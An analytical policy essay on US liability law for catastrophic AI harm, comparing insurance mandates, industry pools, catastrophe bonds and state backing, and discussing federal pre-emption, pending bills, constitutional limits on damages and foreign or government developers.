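### Three insurance duties compared

The effect on prevention depends mainly on how much cover the law requires. In the running example, the developer has $500 billion in assets, an expected gain of $20 billion and a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, after which victims win half the time. If an insurer charges twice what it expects to pay in claims, $20 billion of cover costs $200 million, because the expected claims are 1% × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $100 million.

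| Legal duty | Developer's expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to insure | $2.5 billion | Proceeds |
| Insure for $20 billion, with liability continuing above that | $2.7 billion, including the premium | Proceeds if it can buy the cover |
| Insure for $20 billion, with liability capped there | $0.2 billion, all of it the premium | Proceeds if it can buy the cover |
| Insure for the full $10 trillion | At least $50 billion, even if the insurer makes no profit | Cannot start |

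Without a duty to insure, the developer relies on its own estimate of the risk. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, it thinks $20 billion of cover is worth $10 million. With a duty to insure, it must pay $200 million, because the price depends on the insurer's estimate. That corrects some of the developer's optimism, but the premium is still only 1% of what the developer hopes to gain. Most of the benefit of such a policy comes from the accompanying inspections.

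Capping liability at the insured sum, which is the Price-Anderson approach, reduces the developer's expected cost by more than 90%. In this case, the cap makes the project more attractive than it would be with no insurance requirement.

A duty to insure the full loss stops the project whatever the premium, because insurers don't have enough capital to cover it. If everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was only 0.1%, a premium equal to expected claims would be $5 billion, and the developer would gladly pay it. But Trout estimates the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so the required cover is nine times what the whole industry could lose before becoming insolvent.

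A duty to insure can become a ban at a much smaller sum. Requiring more than the $20 billion commercial maximum would probably have that effect, and at the moment requiring a few billion might too. A legislator who wants only to make developers safer should start with a sum the market can supply and raise it in steps, or let developers deposit money with a trustee instead of buying insurance. The statute would also need an exception for licensed insurers, which the ARCH Act's ban on indemnities lacks.

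### Should insurers decide?

Letting insurers decide whether a project goes ahead has some appeal, because they would lose their own money if they were wrong and they don't share the founders' enthusiasm. A developer that found a convincing way to control AGI could persuade an insurer and proceed without waiting for a new law. This resembles Aguirre's plan to hold AGI back until developers can show it is safe.

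An insurer may refuse to cover a safe project because the law is uncertain or because it lacks capital. It may also agree to cover a dangerous one, because it considers only the claims it might have to pay, and human extinction would produce none. If an insurer with $50 billion in capital sold a $10 trillion policy, it would ignore any loss beyond $50 billion because it would already be bankrupt, much like an underfunded developer. The law would therefore have to require proof that the insurer could pay in full.

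A ban that depends on insurers refusing coverage may also end suddenly. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress required tanker owners to prove they could pay for pollution in American waters. The mutual clubs that insured most of the world's ships refused to provide the new guarantees, and in 1994 the industry warned that oil deliveries might stop. New companies formed to sell the guarantees, and deliveries continued. Those guarantees covered limited sums, and guaranteeing $10 trillion would be much harder, but investors would have a strong reason to find a way around any smaller requirement.

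Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects to relying on insurance at all. Insurance and bonds assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is not true of an existential catastrophe, so the article calls for licensing and a public authority that can stop a project. Direct regulation of this kind is a better way to impose a ban than compulsory insurance. Legislators who want to forbid AGI should vote to forbid it, so that the public knows who made the decision and insurers can't reverse it. Compulsory insurance is better suited to the systems the law still allows.

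### Pools, bonds and state backing

Legislators can also increase the supply of cover, but most ways of doing so make it easier to build AGI.

**An industry pool** would work like the second layer of the Price-Anderson Act. Suppose five developers each promise to pay $50 billion if any of them causes a catastrophe. If each has a 1% chance of causing one and victims win half the time, a developer's expected payment for its four rivals is 4 × 1% × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $1 billion. Adding its own expected liability of $2.5 billion brings the total to $3.5 billion. The added cost gives each company a reason to watch the others, but the total is still far less than the $20 billion gain. The pool might also fail to pay victims, because an AI disaster could ruin the value of all five companies at once, whereas most nuclear operators also earn money from other power plants.

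Investors in **catastrophe bonds** receive high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose their money and it goes to pay claims. The money is held in a trust from the start, so it is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. The public can also use the interest rate to estimate the risk. If investors demanded an extra 5% a year to accept a risk that the developer put at 0.1%, everyone could see that they disagreed with the developer's estimate.

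The market for catastrophe bonds is worth only tens of billions of dollars, and most of it covers natural disasters. Investors like these bonds because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably affect the market, so investors would want higher interest or would not buy the bonds. As with insurance, a developer whose bonds pay for the damage has less to lose, unless the law keeps it liable for more than the bonds cover.

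**State backing** could supply far more money, and some people in the insurance and AI industries are already asking the US government for it. One model is the federal terrorism insurance programme, which pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible until the industry's losses reach $100 billion in a year. Similar cover for AI, if free, would remove both the deterrent and the effective ban, and taxpayers would carry the risk.

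Trout suggests that the government could instead charge developers according to the risk, even for disasters that no private insurer would cover. Because the developer pays beforehand, the charge works like a tax and doesn't depend on courts surviving the catastrophe. In the example, the charge would be $100 billion, and the developer would give up the project. But if officials estimated the risk at 0.1%, the charge would be $10 billion and the developer would go ahead.

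This is the only one of these arrangements that could make a developer pay for the whole risk before development starts. It also leaves the decision to the government, which would face intense lobbying over the estimate. The precedent is discouraging. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, the government provided up to $500 million of cover for each reactor accident but charged only $30 a year for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce, or $90,000 for a reactor of 3,000 megawatts.

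## Enacting the law and keeping it in force

A legislature or court must adopt a new liability rule, and developers can then ask Congress or the Supreme Court to remove it. No American legislator appears to have introduced the ARCH Act since the Future of Life Institute published it in July 2026. Legislators have proposed strict liability for AI in other bills, but none seems to have become law by early December.

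### State law, federal law and the courts

| Route | Main advantage | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | Needs only one legislature and governor | Months, if one party controls the state | Congress can override it |
| Federal statute | Applies nationwide, and can change bankruptcy law and cover federal projects | Years, unless a disaster speeds it up | Needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers |
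| Common law | Needs no new statute | Years, one state at a time | Courts usually have to wait until someone has suffered harm and sued |

New Jersey is considering a strict liability bill. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that legislators introduced it on 5 October and that a committee approved it two weeks later, though neither house has passed it. A chatbot's provider would be liable for any injury to a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill has no catastrophe threshold, so a single injured user could sue. But it protects only users, so a stranger injured by an agent would have no claim under it. It might also cover shops that use customer service chatbots but aren't trying to build AGI.

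State legislators have tended to drop liability to pass other provisions. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that three later state bills focused on transparency and moved away from SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as developer liability. Versions of the California and New York bills are now law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in that month's elections, so more states may be receptive.

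In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under strict liability and for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has circulated a draft bill that includes strict liability and, where developers and deployers both contributed to a harm, joint and several liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

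Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that they are preparing liability legislation. With only 56 seats in the Senate, they would need four Republicans there to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto by President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. Some Republicans, such as Hawley and Blackburn, support strict liability, but probably fewer than the eleven needed to override a veto.

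Courts can consider strict liability claims against AI developers before Congress acts. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman is suing xAI because its chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) reports that her claims include strict liability for a defective design, and that she is suing only the company, not the users who asked for the images. A victory would help other people injured by AI products, but it would not legally classify AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity.

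### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, or a court can infer pre-emption when a state law obstructs a federal scheme. By early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court had pre-empted state AI laws as a class.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to block such laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

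Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could pre-empt laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but the pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's. The Justice Department and xAI sued over the law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

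The White House also sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026. It would bar states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The administration justifies this by calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A statute based on this framework would probably pre-empt most of the ARCH Act, including any liability for models that criminals misuse.

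The wording of a federal pre-emption clause can determine whether a state liability law survives. A draft bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Developers could have argued that the ARCH Act regulates development by making it more expensive. The Supreme Court has accepted similar arguments about damages, and a ban on state "regulating" could end victims' claims even after catastrophic harm, according to an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website.

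In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas only: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The ARCH Act would probably survive because liability is not one of the three areas.

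Other parts of a liability scheme would be less secure. Aguirre's exemptions rely on approved safety cases, and the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines auditing to include certification and "other approval" connected with developing a model. A state could reply that no developer has to claim an exemption, but that reply would not cover a requirement to report escaped agents, which is plainly incident reporting. The bill would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, so victims could not sue an auditor that had carelessly approved a dangerous model.

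Even a clause that does not mention liability leaves some risk of implied pre-emption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. A developer that had passed a federal audit could similarly argue that strict liability penalizes what the government approved. Victims would cite *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a state from awarding punitive damages for plutonium contamination. Radioactive contamination is a closer comparison than a missing airbag, but the Court in *Silkwood* relied partly on evidence that Congress had expected such claims to continue.

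The FRONTIER Act may change before it passes. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes. Whatever version returns in January, supporters of liability should ask for an added sentence stating that the act does not limit damages under state law for harm caused by an AI model. The July version's protection for general laws that do not target AI developers would not cover the ARCH Act.

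### Harm in other states

The ARCH Act applies if a resident of the state is harmed, if the harm occurs there, or if people in the state can use the model. The last test makes the act almost a national law. If New Jersey passed it and a Californian company's model caused an explosion in Texas, the Texan victims could claim under New Jersey law because people in New Jersey can use the model.

A court would probably reject that claim. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot apply its law to claims it has no significant connection to. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Court stopped California's courts from hearing claims against an out-of-state drug company by people who had not taken the drug or been injured in California.

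Victims in New Jersey would be in a much stronger position. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court let people sue a carmaker in the state where they lived and were injured, because the company served that market. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. A state can therefore impose expensive conditions on what companies sell there.

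A drafter should limit damages to harm that occurs in the state or to its residents, but count deaths elsewhere towards the threshold of 100. If only deaths in the state counted, a model could kill 60 people in each of ten states without triggering the act in any of them.

The industry objects that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to follow. Ball's draft federal statute makes this argument about state rules for designing and training models, though it would preserve state common law. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the trade association head Matt Schruers cites laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the data they can keep to do it. Liability rules do not conflict in this way, because a developer can owe damages in New Jersey and not in Ohio without building two models.

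### Limits on damages

The Supreme Court's limits on the ratio between punitive damages and compensation don't apply to the ARCH Act's main remedy, which is compensation. The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses are subject to both those limits and *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), which forbids a jury to use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Weil would base the award mostly on harm that such people might have suffered.

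One helpful precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But the party that sued would have borne that potential loss.

A legislature could avoid these rulings by making the penalty for a near miss payable to the state. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines would then apply, which forbids fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence. Nobody knows how a court would apply that test to a $100 billion fine for an accident that injured 50 people but could have led to a catastrophe.

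### Model outputs as speech

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice should be treated the same way. Strict liability is especially vulnerable to this free-speech argument, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that even defamation requires some fault. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, however, the judge was not prepared at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

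The First Amendment defence is much weaker for an agent that contaminates a water supply or steals passwords, because those are acts rather than speech, even though the agent carries them out with code. The defence is therefore a smaller obstacle to liability for general autonomous AI than for chatbots.

Information that helps a criminal is harder to classify. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court allowed a claim against the publisher of a manual for hired killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. AI developers do not have that intent. Some courts have also treated computer code as speech, which could help a developer that publishes its model's weights. The drafter should put liability for an agent's acts and liability for information in separate clauses, so that the first can stay in force if a court strikes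 down the second.

### Models already released

The AI LEAD Act would apply to suits filed after its enactment even if the harm happened before it, which Mondaq says may be a due process problem. The ARCH Act would take effect 90 days after enactment and does not mention models released earlier.

The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on retroactive liability. In 1976 it let Congress make coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law passed. In 1998 it rejected a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after the company had stopped mining coal, though no majority agreed on the reason.

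Whether the act covers models released before it took effect matters little for prevention, since no law can deter a release that has already happened. A reasonable rule would cover future harm from any model that its developer still runs and could withdraw. It would cover published weights only if the developer published them after the act took effect.

### Developers abroad

A developer does not avoid liability just by moving its laboratory abroad, because courts usually apply the law of the place where the harm occurs. Whether they can collect damages depends on whether the company has assets within their reach. If a developer moved to Dubai but kept selling to American businesses, an American court could still seize its American bank accounts and data centres, and the payments its customers there owed it.

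The company could also leave the American market. Suppose 40% of its expected $20 billion gain comes from American customers. Leaving would cost it $8 billion, so it would stay as long as it expected to pay less than that in liability. The original expected liability of $2.5 billion would not make it leave. But with Weil's larger punitive award, the expected liability exceeded $50 billion, and the company would do better to go abroad and keep the remaining $12 billion. Liability large enough to stop a project can therefore drive it abroad instead, unless other large markets impose similar rules.

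Courts have less power over companies that have always been foreign. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a worker who lost four fingers in a British-made machine in New Jersey could not sue the manufacturer there because it had not directed its business at the state. But Congress can give federal courts wider jurisdiction over foreign defendants than state courts can exercise, as the Court held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025).

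The AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States, according to Congress.wiki. The agent can receive court papers but does not have to hold money. The United States has no general treaty that requires other countries to enforce its courts' judgments, and many foreign courts refuse to enforce punitive damages. A stronger law would make foreign developers deposit money or provide a guarantee before selling in the United States, as Congress required for oil tankers.

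These measures don't work against a foreign developer that gives its model away. Anyone can download published weights, so the developer may have no American sales or assets to lose. The American business that deploys the model may then be the only defendant a court can reach, but the ARCH Act exempts it. The AI LEAD Act handles this better by letting some deployers leave a case only if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

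### Government projects

The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows suits against the government, covers negligent and wrongful acts but not strict liability, even for dangerous activities. It also excludes decisions that involve policy judgment, which would probably include a decision to build AGI. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court rejected claims under the Act from victims of the 1947 Texas City disaster, in which fertilizer made under a federal programme exploded aboard ships and killed more than 500 people.

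Private companies working for the government have some protection as well. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A developer that built an autonomous cyberweapon to the Pentagon's design might meet this test, but one selling the army its ordinary commercial model would struggle to do so. Agencies can also promise to indemnify some contractors for unusually hazardous defence work.

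A state cannot remove these protections, because they come from federal law. If strict liability made private AGI projects too expensive, companies could look for government contracts and continue the work where liability is weakest. Only Congress could prevent this, and it might be reluctant to do so for projects it was funding.

### The politics

AI companies disagree about liability. OpenAI backs the Illinois bill that would shield developers. Anthropic told CBS News that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and instead supported a bill requiring independent audits and incident reports (*Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*).

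Companies have also called for federal regulation, mostly rules on testing and disclosure. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a dangerous model with a judge's approval. The company's description of the bill in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* covers testing, independent evaluation and security, but not damages. The draft would override some state laws, so a developer can sincerely support regulation that leaves victims with fewer remedies. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", and he still opposes binding new rules despite the companies' requests.

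The main argument for protecting developers by federal law is that liability would hinder innovation. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compares a model to an electric motor. If motor makers had to pay whenever someone misused a motor, he argues, the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. The article argues that Congress should separate users' liability from researchers' and give AI the kind of protection internet companies have. Ng's comparison is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse, but a weaker one against the ARCH Act, which applies only after a catastrophe.

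Schruers's trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Most of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and legislators can learn little from the estimate about a law limited to catastrophes.

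Polls show support for regulating AI, but not specifically for strict liability. Hendrix reports that in a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because that question combined AI with data centres, the result includes voters who were mainly worried about their electricity bills. Neither question covered who should pay for an AI disaster or whether preventing one would be worth losing useful products.

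### The order of work

A drafter should first settle the law's purpose, because a law meant to stop AGI must put much more money at stake than one meant to make AGI safer. The drafter should settle the savings clause next, because Congress may take up a new FRONTIER Act early in 2027.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the law should stop AGI or make it safer | Political agreement |
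| 2. Obtain a clause protecting state damages claims in any federal AI bill | Political agreement |
| 3. Replace the ARCH Act's circular definition with capabilities that evaluators can test | Technical research, then political agreement |
| 4. Correct the liability clauses and limit them to local victims | Political agreement; the legal points are mostly settled |
| 5. Write separate clauses for an agent's acts and for harmful information | New legal research on strict liability and free speech |
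| 6. Set a penalty for near misses | New legal research on excessive fines |
| 7. Stop companies from paying their executives' damages | New legal research, if a state acts alone, on conflicts with Delaware's courts |
| 8. Set insurance requirements and make foreign developers provide security | Political agreement on the sums; new legal research on how far a state can burden foreign trade |
| 9. Extend liability to federal projects and contractors | Political agreement in Congress |
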